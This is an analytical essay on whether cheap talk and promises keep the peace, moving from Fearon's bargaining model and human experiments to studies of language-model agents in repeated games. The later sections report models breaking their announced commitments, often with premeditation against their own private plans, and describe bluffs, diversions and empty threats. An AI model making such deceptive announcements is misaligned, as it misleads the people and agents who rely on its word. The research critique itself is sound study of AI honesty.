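Suppose, in Fearon's model, that the disputed land is worth 10, each side has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side loses 2 from fighting, win or lose. War is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each. Both sides prefer any split that gives North between 3 and 7, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. The river (6 and 4) and the ridge (4 and 6) both fall within it. The width of the range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

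The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble on winning everything and that they can divide the land finely enough. If the only possible lines gave one side 8 and the other 2, the side with 2 would rather fight. Fearon doubts that trouble dividing the land explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal.

Private information gives a better explanation. Suppose North makes a single demand, which South can accept or answer with war. North thinks there is a 75% chance that war would reduce South's payoff by 2 and a 25% chance that it would reduce it by only 0.5. South will settle for 3 if it expects to lose 2, but will fight if offered less than 4.5 when it expects to lose 0.5. North can demand 5.5 and be sure of peace. If it demands 7 instead, it has a 75% chance of getting 7 and a 25% chance of a war worth 3 to it, for an average of 6. North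 will take that risk if it cares only about its average payoff.

If South can speak before North makes its demand, a South with the lower cost would say that it is ready to fight. But if this persuaded North to offer 4.5, a South that would settle for 3 would say the same thing. North therefore learns nothing and still demands 7, and the chance of war remains 25%. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, free announcements change neither the demand nor the overall risk of war, as long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random. Talk can do more in other kinds of bargaining. Fearon cites work by Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a cheap message credibly shows that someone is willing to negotiate seriously.

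Governments have also struggled to make their statements believed. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster from St Petersburg and largely discounted the warning. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's mere claims about this, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is costly, but Fearon points out that such signals can also raise the risk of war.

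Even without secrets, no border may be safe if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins 60% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 6 − 2 = 4, so each side needs at least 4 to keep the peace, and the range shrinks to between 4 and 6. At 70%, only an equal split remains. Above that, neither side could believe the other's promise to respect any border, because each would gain by breaking the agreement first, even though both would still prefer some splits to war.

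The choice of border can also affect who would win a later war. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was that it did not trust Stalin to take the islands without using them to press for more. An agent might similarly refuse a fair share of the land if the proposed border left its neighbour with the high ground.

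### Threats that cost nothing

A threat to retaliate may be hard to believe, since carrying it out may hurt the defender. In a game from *Credible Threats* (2025), the first player can either share, which gives them 7 and the second player 13, or grab. The second player can then accept the grab, which gives the first player 17 and the second 3, or punish it, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about these payoffs will accept 3 rather than 0, so on the standard view, threatening to punish should not deter the first player from grabbing.

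Tingley and Walter (2011) found in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* that empty threats could deter people. In their experiment, a defender faced eight challengers one after another. Each challenger decided whether to enter, and if they entered, the defender decided whether to fight or concede. One third of defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting. The rest were weak, earning 160 for conceding and 70 for fighting. Challengers did not know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

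*Reputation Building in International Relations* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment in which everybody knew that a defender would face eight challengers. A weak defender that concedes early reveals its weakness and encourages every later challenger to enter, so it may do better to fight at first and look strong. The experiment found that people generally do build such reputations. Doubt about whether an opponent is weak or strong can therefore keep the peace in early rounds, even when players know when the game will end.

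The participants first played without messages. Then each defender had to tell each new challenger whether it would fight, in a message that no later challenger could see. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight, so the threats should change nothing. Defenders did threaten in 91% of cases, but the threats still deterred many challengers at first. In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there were no messages, compared with 38% of those who received a threat. When nobody had challenged a defender in the first round, entry in the second fell from 100% to 52%. After that, the threats stopped deterring challengers, who by then had more of the defender's record to judge by.

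The threats seemed to affect the people who made them too. Defenders who were assigned the weak type fought in the first round 16 percentage points more often on average when they could send threats, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game. They also consider that some people may dislike lying or want to stick to what they have said.

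Only 16 people played as challengers. Everybody also played the silent version first, so practice may account for some of the change. Tingley and Walter think practice is unlikely to explain the result, because entry had changed little over five repetitions of the silent game. If language-model agents respond the same way, an experiment that stopped after a round or two would make threats look more effective than they would be over a long game.

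## Whether messages reduce attacks in repeated two-player games

In Tingley and Walter's experiment, threats deterred people for about a round, though they should have had no effect. Language models also fight less when they can send each other messages, but it is hard to show that the content of the messages is the cause.

### A game that ends at the first attack

Chupilkin ran the attack-or-do-nothing game in four versions, 20 times per version with each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. Both agents in a game used the same model. The share of games that ended in war fell from 65% without messages to 42.5% with them. The paper's totals imply these war rates for each model:

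| Model | No messages | Messages | Three agents, no messages | Known ten-period end, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All games | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

Agents fought 18 fewer wars when they could send messages, and Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for 17 of the 18. GPT-5's 5-point drop reflects one game out of 20, and Sonnet fought no wars even without messages.

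Adding a third agent raises the war rate partly because there is one more agent that might attack. If two agents each attacked independently half the time, both would hold back in a quarter of games, which matches GPT-5 Mini's 75% war rate. Three such agents would all hold back in an eighth of games, for a war rate of 87.5%. The same calculation for every model predicts an overall rate of about 71%, but the actual rate was 81%. Most of the difference comes from Sonnet. When the length of the game was unknown, it never attacked in a pair but went to war in six of its 20 three-agent games. Chupilkin did not test messages in games with a third agent or a known ending, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether messages help in the conditions where war was most common.

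Messages also made wars more often one-sided. Only one agent attacked in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, compared with 25 of the 52 without. Chupilkin concludes that messages are especially good at preventing both sides from attacking at once. However, mutual attacks would also become rarer if each agent simply attacked less often. If the two agents decided independently, we would expect about 26 mutual attacks without messages and 12 with them, based on the war rates in the table. The actual numbers were 27 and 7, so the lower attack rate explains most of the drop, and the remaining difference of five games could be chance.

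The improvement for agents that never attacked was smaller than the fall in wars suggests. Of these agents, 31% were attacked in the games without messages and 23% in the games with messages.

### What the agents wrote

GPT-5's messages were the most varied. About 29% proposed procedures, such as requiring an agent to announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before ending the peace. An agent that gave this notice would probably face a mutual attack, which is worse for it than continued peace, so it would have no reason to give notice. A promise to follow the rule is therefore as hard to believe as a plain promise not to attack. Another 49% of the messages openly argued for attacking.

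The other models' messages were more peaceful. GPT-5 Mini repeated a short pledge: "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?" Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership in 37% of its messages, and Gemini wrote about shared long-term gains in 36% of its messages. Gemini argued for attacking in 9% of its messages, and Sonnet almost never did.

These percentages are shares of all messages, and peaceful games produce far more messages. Two agents that keep the peace for ten periods write 20 messages, while two that go to war in the first period write only two. GPT-5 kept the peace in only two games with messages, and those games produced about half of its messages, so its proposals for rules may come largely from those two games.

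The same problem affects the agents' private notes about their reasons. Remarks about trust and signalling rose from 5% of entries in games without messages to 14% in games with them. Chupilkin takes this as a sign that messages changed how the agents reasoned. But agents at peace write more entries and have a longer record of trust to mention, so peace could have caused the rise rather than the other way around.

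### Messages that nobody had read yet

War broke out in the first period in 51 games without messages and 33 games with them, and this difference of 18 games accounts for the whole drop in wars. Chupilkin attributes the drop to agents using messages to propose rules, recall past cooperation and reassure each other. This is unlikely because, by Chupilkin's description, agents could not read each other's messages until the second period.

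Messages could prevent few wars because agents could read them only after the first period, and pairs that got through that period rarely went to war later, even without messages. Of the pairs that got through, one of 29 later went to war in the silent version and one of 47 did with messages.

Something other than what the neighbour said must therefore have made agents more peaceful at the start. They may have expected talk to help later. An attack ends the game, so an agent that expects messages to keep the peace has more to lose by attacking immediately. This would be a real effect of cheap talk, but it would come from expecting messages rather than from their content.

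Another possibility is that the prompt itself suggested cooperation. Agents filled in a message field in every version of the game, but only one version's prompt told them that the other agent would see the message. A model may associate public messages with negotiations and agreements, whatever the payoffs. Or an agent about to promise peace in public may choose a move that matches its promise.

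The program may also have worked differently than described. Chupilkin reports that in one GPT-5 game, an agent proposed peace and the other responded that it was attacking now. If this was a real response, the second agent had read the first one's message before moving, and the content could have mattered. The code would show whether agents could read messages before moving, and Chupilkin promises to deposit it before publication. The paper's annex includes only the prompt for the silent version, not the one that described the message channel.

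A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would tell some agents that they could exchange messages, but never deliver any. Other agents would read each other's messages before their first move. If both groups were equally peaceful, the prospect of talk or the wording of the prompt would be enough to explain the effect.

### Steadier play over ten rounds

Lorè and colleagues avoided the timing problem by showing each agent the other's message before every move. Each game lasted ten rounds whatever the agents did, so an agent could retaliate or make peace again. They tested Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. Each model has between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

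The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift and a game called harmony, in which cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. The prompt described each game either neutrally or as a situation between competing firms, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. The experiment included 19,200 pairs, with 100 for each combination, with and without messages.

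The average switching rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and description, messages made play steadier in 71 and less steady in five, with no clear effect in the other 20.

The first of these rates is oddly high. An agent that chooses at random, playing move A with probability p, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A higher rate means that the agent tends to switch from its previous move. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their move in every round. These two models account for 87% of the average fall in switching.

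Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid repeating one's last answer would produce this alternation, but they did not test this explanation. The alternation does not look like strategy, because Qwen and Granite did it even in harmony, where one of the two moves is always worse. It does not look like retaliation either. Two agents that copied each other's last move would never switch if they started with the same one, but most of the pairs that alternated perfectly in harmony and snowdrift switched between both playing A and both playing B.

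In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026), two of the same researchers, had already seen this instability in the prisoner's dilemma. They tested the same four models and measured how far a group's average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve. Messages made the average significantly steadier in 17 of 24 cases. However, an average can hide alternation, which the later switching measure detects.

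Randomness in the models' output did not cause the instability in the earlier experiments. Lore and Heydari repeated the games with temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero. Without messages, the average still swung widely in 11 of the 12 cases with Qwen and Granite, and messages removed nearly all of this movement.

### Fewer defections

Agents that switch moves less often could be keeping the peace or attacking repeatedly, so it matters which move they settled on. In the prisoner's dilemma, where move A was to cooperate, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them. Rounds with at least one defection therefore fell from 58% to 28%. Across all four games, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents played A by 26 to 30 percentage points.

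The results for the prisoner's dilemma differ a good deal by model:

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 85% | 13% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 | 95% | 24% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 | 44% | 22% | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon 3 | 52% | 36% | 70% | 80% |

An agent that alternates its moves cooperates half the time, whatever the game. Much of the gain for Qwen and Granite may therefore come from messages interrupting an alternation that had little to do with their neighbour. Gemma and Falcon alternated less, so their gains of 9 to 11 points are probably a better estimate of how much messages help agents that already respond to the game.

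Messages may have produced even these gains partly or entirely by making the models favour whichever option came first. The cooperative move was called A and came first in the instructions in every game, and the researchers never swapped the labels, so they cannot rule this out.

Messages made play less steady in five cases, all involving friends or colleagues. Falcon switched more when messaging a friend in snowdrift and harmony. Gemma switched more when messaging a friend in the stag hunt and harmony, and when messaging a colleague in the stag hunt. Lore and Heydari had seen a similar pattern at zero temperature, where Falcon and Gemma played with perfect regularity except when friends could send messages. Their suggested explanation, that friendly language clashes with a game that rewards defection, cannot explain the later cases in the stag hunt and harmony, because mutual cooperation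 gives both players their highest payoff in those games.

### Replacing a message with filler

The agents in these games were instructed not to disclose their move or strategy in a message. If they obeyed, they could express goodwill but could not make the kind of promise that Farrell and Rabin analyse, such as "I will respect the border". The prompt for games with messages also included a long explanation of the messaging phase, which agents in games without messages did not get.

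Extra or different wording can by itself change how models play. When Lore and Heydari rewrote the game's instructions without changing the rules, Qwen played much more steadily in the competing-firms scenario, even without messages. The typical distance between the group's cooperation rate and the smooth curve fell from 41 percentage points to 13.

To test how the message text affects decisions, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages, changing only the latest message each time. They either replaced it with filler about the colour of the sky and the number of sides on a square, presented the same filler as a message from the other agent, or deleted the message.

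They then read off the probability that the model gave to each move. If an agent plays A with probability p in one round and q in the next, its moves will differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This can be rewritten as:

(p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how much the agent's preference changed between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each round. If the agent's probability of choosing an action falls from 90% to 10%, it has an 82% chance of switching, and 64 of those percentage points come from the change in preference. If the probability stays at 50%, the agent has a 50% chance of switching, all of it due to indecision.

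The next table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text lowered the chance of switching, compared with no message. A negative number means the text made switching more likely.

| Model | Real message | Filler | Filler presented as a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

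Only Qwen benefited clearly more from a real message than from filler. Both made it favor one choice more strongly within each round, but filler did little to keep that preference consistent between rounds, which a real message did. For Falcon, filler such as facts about the sky steadied play as much as the other agent's messages.

Real messages did better than filler with every model when both appeared to come from the other agent. Lorè and colleagues take this as evidence that content matters, but part of the gap exists because the filler did harm. An irrelevant reply to a question about the border, such as a statement that squares have four sides, may be more unsettling than no reply.

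The effects are also small next to those in the full games. There, messages cut Qwen's switching by 83 points, but the latest message accounts for only 13. Messages cut Granite's switching by 74 points, but the latest message had no measurable benefit. The replays kept all the earlier messages and the steady play that followed them, so they cannot show what would have happened if the agents had never talked. The rest of the effect could come from those earlier messages, the agents' own past promises or the different instructions.

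Another test gives better evidence that the models respond to what a message means. The researchers inserted a sentence in which the other agent said it intended either to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or to put its own score first. They also varied whether that agent had just played A or B. After B, the selfish sentence made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch than the friendly one did. After A, it made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch. Gemma therefore switched more often when the other agent's message conflicted with its last move, which would not happen if every message had the same effect. Granite followed a similar pattern, but Qwen's differences were under 4 points after either move.

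Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma. They computed the average difference between a model's activity after the friendly sentence and after the selfish one, then removed that component whenever the model chose a move. At the most sensitive point in Qwen, switching between moves rose from 6% to 70%. This suggests that Qwen uses some of the same internal information to read a message and to keep its play steady. But they did not remove a random component for comparison in these games, so some of the disruption may have come from removing any component at all.

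When Lore and Heydari cut the messages between two agents from a sentence to one word, Qwen and Granite each still became significantly steadier in five of the six settings. Falcon did not become steadier. In groups of 50 agents connected at random, where each agent sent the same word to all its neighbours, Qwen and Gemma became less steady than they were without messages. Full sentences did not have this effect, so a short message that makes two agents steadier may make a larger group less steady.

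### People who talk to a model first

Experiments in which people play against a model can show whether messages change the person's behavior, the model's, or both. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people in two British laboratories, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each person played seven of these games, and the model had no memory of earlier ones.

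Without chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. They cooperated in 84% with one chat before each game and in 85% with a chat before every round. The model cooperated in the first round roughly 90% of the time or more in every condition, so almost all the change in first-round moves came from the people.

People did not need much confidence in the model to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player either always defects or cooperates until the other side defects, and thinks the other side will follow one of these two plans. Over a whole game, the player can expect:

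| | Other side cooperates until a defection | Other side always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until a defection** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

Cooperating gains 45 points against a cooperative partner and loses 17 against one that always defects, so it is the better plan for anyone who thinks the partner is more than 27% likely to be cooperative. Yet about 40% of people who could not chat played as if they had chosen to always defect, while almost nobody did after chatting. Peace was possible with or without chat, and chatting seems to have helped people expect it, but this is an inference because Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected.

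Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat and in 27% of games with a single chat. When it broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The model seldom did, so later chats had little to repair, which may be why they added less than one percentage point. In the earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that this one was based on, pairs of people gained 11 points from chatting before every round instead of only once. However, their game sometimes misreported a player's move, which would have given the players more to discuss.

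In 98% of the chats before the game, the model stated a rule for how it would play, usually that it would cooperate as long as the person did and respond to a defection by defecting. The person stated a rule in only 21% of the chats. The model's rule was useful to the person because a promise to cooperate, backed by retaliation, can be an equilibrium when the game is likely to continue.

Players followed through less reliably on threats than on promises. In games with a chat before every round, they carried out only half of their threats to punish when the other side had defected. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as bluffing by the participants, but the model wrote about 97% of the threats. The figure is therefore mainly evidence about GPT-5.2, which may have tended to use messages rather than punishment to restore cooperation.

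People cooperated no less with the model than with each other. A further group chatted with another person before every round and cooperated 76% of the time, about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model. The difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

One weakness in the comparison between chat and silence is that the people who chatted with the model were in Lancaster, while those who played it in silence were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to make no difference, since both groups were similar students following the same procedure, and 35 points would be a large gap between two universities. The study also does not separate the effect of the model's stated rule from the effect of having any conversation. That would require another group who chatted with the model about something unrelated to the game.

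## Whether agents do what they announced

Anwar and Georgalos found GPT-5.2's empty threats by comparing its messages with its moves. Researchers can check promises in the same way, including in map games such as Diplomacy. If North announces that it will respect the border and then raids, researchers can see that it broke its promise. They can't tell from that alone whether North lied or changed its mind, or whether South lost anything by believing it.

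### Comparing the plan, the announcement and the move

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues try to separate lies from changes of mind by asking each agent for a private plan before it speaks. At a border, a promise of peace could turn out in four ways:

| Private plan | Announcement | Move | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Respect | Respect | Honest |
| Raid | Respect | Raid | Premeditated |
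| Respect | Respect | Raid | Impulsive |
| Raid | Respect | Respect | Planned lie, not carried out |

The commitment-breaking rate includes the second and third rows. The premeditation rate is the share of those broken announcements that already contradicted the agent's own plan. If agents break 40 out of 100 announcements, and 30 of those 40 contradicted the plan, the commitment-breaking rate is 40% and the premeditation rate is 75%.

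Both rates include mismatches in either direction. An agent that plans to respect the border, threatens to raid and then does not raid has also broken its announcement with premeditation.

In games with more than two options, the plan, announcement and move can all differ. For example, an agent might plan to catch five fish, announce two and catch three. Shi and colleagues write that this is not premeditated, but their formula counts it as premeditated. The premeditation rates are therefore less certain in the three games with six options.

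### Promises assigned to the models

In 2025, Taylor and Bergen found that language models sometimes misrepresent their intended moves in simple games when it benefits them, even without instructions to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues asked who gains and who loses when models break their word. They tested nine models from six companies in six single-round games with three, four or five players. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its move. They repeated each prompt five times and used the model's most common answer.

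On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

However, the models had not chosen these announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that if a model departs from an assigned announcement, it would probably depart from its own too. This is plausible but not certain, since an agent that chooses its own words can announce what it means to do.

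The scenarios attributed every possible announcement to the agent equally often. An agent that ignored its announcement would therefore still keep it by chance half the time in the three games with two options and a sixth of the time in the three games with six. Overall, it would break 66.7% of its announcements, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The average model broke 56.6%, only about 10 percentage points below this chance baseline.

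### Who gained and who lost

Breaking a promise sometimes helps everybody. Suppose three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the first agent catches only one, the lake survives and every agent keeps its catch.

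Shi and colleagues sorted broken promises by their effects on the agent that broke them and on the group, assuming that every other agent did what it had announced. They then calculated how often models broke a promise in each of these ways when they had the opportunity.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
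| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent gains nothing or loses, and the group gains | 27.7% |
| Neither the agent nor the group gains | 19.3% |

A raid across a settled border belongs in the second row. The average is 38.4%, but models varied widely. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time it had announced the cheap one. In public goods, where players contribute tokens to a shared pool, it gave less than it had announced every time it had announced a contribution. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in public goods.

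A model can break its announcements more often than another and still do less harm. In the five-player diner's dilemma, Meta's Llama 3.3 broke 60% of its announcements and GPT-5 broke 50%. But GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one in nine out of ten scenarios, including every scenario in which it had announced the expensive one.

### Did the models know they were breaking a promise?

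The prompts also asked agents for brief reasons, and another model, GPT-5.1, classified the reasons given for 20,428 broken announcements. In about half of these cases, the agent did not mention the announcement. In another 30%, it acknowledged the change in neutral language, such as "reconsidering". The agent described the change as something like a lie or a defection, or reasoned about it strategically, in only 16% of cases.

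The models also differed widely in how often they mentioned their announcements. GPT-5-mini failed to mention its announcement in 83% of cases, which is consistent with it ignoring what it had supposedly said. Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, failed to do so in 19% of cases.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these models were pursuing a higher payoff without reflecting on the promise, rather than deliberately deceiving. This seems reasonable, but a brief explanation can leave out a lot, and a model is unlikely to discuss a promise it never made. Some cases may not be lies. In one published example, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish. Its reasoning favored keeping that promise and concluded that zero was best, but the experiment recorded a catch of five.

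### Promises the models chose themselves

In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, agents wrote their own announcements. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, over ten rounds of the same six games. They ran 126 conditions, 18 with groups of a single model and 108 with mixed groups, and played each one 20 times. In the single-model groups, the agents broke their announcements at these rates:

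| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Public goods | Each player gains by keeping its tokens | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Tragedy of the commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must give up a reward or everyone suffers | 29% | 62% | 66% |
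| El Farol bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Diner's dilemma | The group shares the cost of each expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama had the widest range, from 10% to 99%. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for the same model, but 0% is Claude's lowest rate and 98.6% is Llama's highest.

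The agents did what they announced most often in weakest link, the only one of the six games in which all players prefer the same outcome. If everyone makes full effort, each player gets 5, and a player that cuts its effort by one step gets 4. An announcement of full effort is therefore self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because a sender who expects the others to make full effort will want to do the same. The Claude agents followed through on every announcement and earned 5 in every round.

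Even in weakest link, agents can keep their promises and still earn little. In the fourth round, GPT-5.2 agents broke only 1% of their announcements but earned 0.64 on average. They had mostly announced that they would make little effort, and then did so.

In these groups, 79% of the announcements that agents broke already differed from their private plans when they were made. The share was above 99% for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma, but 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where almost all its broken announcements were apparent changes of mind.

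### What changed over ten rounds

Averaged across the 18 single-model conditions, the commitment-breaking rate fell from 70% in the first round to 50% in the second and 44% in the last. Shi and colleagues describe four patterns behind this average:

- **Stable high rates:** GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, as did Llama in the El Farol bar.
- **A rapid fall:** Claude went from 100% to 6% after one round of the diner's dilemma, then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 and Claude both fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in public goods, though GPT-5.2 took several rounds.
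- **A gradual fall:** Claude went from 95% to 41% in the tragedy of the commons, and Llama from 72% to 10% in weakest link.
- **A rise:** GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33% in the volunteer's dilemma.

The rapid falls could mean that agents learned from experience that deception did not benefit them, or that Claude became more truthful because it had new evidence that it had a reputation to protect. The published prompts for the first round do not mention further rounds. An agent would get this information only afterwards, when the program prompted it to rate the other players and then showed it those ratings in the next round.

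Two models could also become equally truthful while behaving very differently. In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. By the last round, GPT-5.2 groups earned 5.03, so their agents were contributing almost nothing and saying so. Claude groups were equally truthful but more cooperative. They earned 6.07, which means an average contribution of just over two of the five tokens.

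### When broken promises caused harm

The clearest harm came in the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one player volunteers, the volunteers get 0 and everybody else gets 1. If nobody does, everybody loses 5. In the first round of all 20 games, every Llama agent lost 5, so nobody had volunteered. The agents broke 98% of their announcements, so nearly all of them had said they would volunteer.

In the Claude groups, too, no agent volunteered in the first round of any game, although 60% had promised to. An agent does better to stay out if it believes someone else will volunteer, so a credible promise from one agent can lead the others to break theirs. Five neighbours could likewise each promise to guard a mountain pass and then all leave it undefended.

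The rise in GPT-5.2's broken promises in this game also seems to have been harmful. Shi and colleagues suggest that its agents learned to take advantage of other volunteers. But the average payoffs imply that the number of games with no volunteers rose from between one and three of the 20 in the first round to seven or eight in the last, so if the agents were trying to take advantage of each other, they were often all doing it at the same time.

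### When broken announcements were not betrayals

A broken announcement is a betrayal only if somebody relied on it and lost out. When Llama agents in the diner's dilemma announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, anyone who believed them paid less than expected, because the diners split the bill. Nearly all the agents cooperated in every round, yet they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, close to the minimum.

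Self-interest does not easily explain these false announcements. A diner who plans to order the cheap dish gains nothing by announcing the expensive one, and might encourage others to order it. If Llama always did the opposite of what it announced, a listener could also learn to predict its move by reversing the message.

The same habit did more harm in the El Farol bar game. Each player gets 10 for going if fewer than half the group goes, loses 5 for going if the bar is overcrowded, and gets 0 for staying home. Llama agents earned almost exactly 0 while breaking 99% of their announcements, so nearly all of them announced that they would go and then stayed home. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. In a border dispute, this would be like both sides claiming a valley and then leaving it empty.

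### One Llama among four Claudes

In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish, which worked well when they played with other Llama agents but poorly in mixed groups. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 per round on average, while each Claude agent earned 2.62.

The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8. The cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five players order the expensive dish, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. If Llama alone orders the cheap one, the bill falls from 40 to 34 and each share falls to 6.8. Llama then gets 5 − 6.8 = −1.8 and each Claude gets 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. (The paper's list of payoffs has these last two figures the wrong way round.)

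If the Claudes always order the expensive dish and Llama orders the cheap one with probability q, the average payoffs are:

- for Llama, 2 − 3.8q
- for each Claude, 2 + 1.2q

Both reported payoffs give a q of about 0.52, so Llama ordered the cheap dish in roughly half the rounds. Each time it did, it lost 3.8 and each Claude gained 1.2.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how models interpret announcements. On this account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own move to fit, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat it as cheap talk. Llama would then order the cheap dish because it treated the others' promises to do so as commitments.

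The paper's figures make this unlikely for the group with four Claudes. The Claudes broke only 14% of their announcements, so they mostly said they would order the expensive dish and then did. Llama's order matched a Claude's announcement 55% of the time, while a Claude's order matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. If Llama were following the announcements, we would expect the 55% figure to be higher.

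A simpler explanation is that Llama kept doing what it did among other Llamas. Since the Claudes almost always ordered the expensive dish, the 80% match implies that Llama announced that dish about 80% of the time. Together with its payoff and its commitment-breaking rate of 55%, this implies that Llama announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one in more than four rounds out of ten. It lost mainly because it ordered the cheap dish while the others ordered the expensive one, rather than because it believed false promises.

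The mismatch explanation better fits the results when Llama played with four GPT-5.2 agents. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements, mostly by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, so Llama had false promises to believe. Llama earned 0.82 per round, compared with 2.37 for each GPT-5.2 agent.

Announcing last, after hearing everybody else, did not protect Llama. Its average payoff fell from 0.02 to −0.10 among Claudes and from 0.82 to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents. A single Claude announcing first among four Llamas earned 5.99 per round, while the Llamas earned 1.95 each. The results for pairs were less consistent. Two Llamas earned much less than the three Claudes they played with, but two Llamas earned more than the three GPT-5.2 agents they played with, by 4.38 to 1.53.

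Shi and colleagues conclude that people who combine models from different companies should test them together, because the models may not understand announcements in the same way. Such testing is sensible even if the models understand each other and differ only in how willing they are to hold back, though the remedy would then be different. A shared definition of a promise could help a misunderstood agent, but it would do little for one that keeps respecting a border while its neighbours openly raid.

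### Did the prompts invite the lies?

Asking agents separately for a plan and an announcement may suggest to them that the two should differ. Before the final move, the program also shows the agent its plan again and prompts it for its "ACTUAL" action. The prompt describes this action as "PRIVATE", although every player sees the moves after the round.

This reminder may encourage the agent to follow its plan instead of its announcement, which would raise both rates. Llama gained nothing from its false announcements in the diner's dilemma, so the prompts could have caused them. If an agent has only two options and thinks it ought to mislead people, it can do so only by announcing the option it doesn't intend to choose.

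In an experiment without private plans, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 2026) had 20 GPT-5-mini agents build armies and industry, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared natural resource. In some versions, agents could declare whom they would attack on the next turn, or that they would attack nobody. Some declarations were false even when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and false declarations were more common when it gave permission.

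Most of the increase came from bluffs, where an agent announced an attack but held back, and diversions, where it announced one target and attacked another. Little came from backstabbing, where an agent declared no attack and then attacked. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how far to trust a promise of peace, because agents that seldom promised peace would have had few chances to backstab. Some false declarations may have been honest changes of plan, since an agent's situation could change before the next turn.

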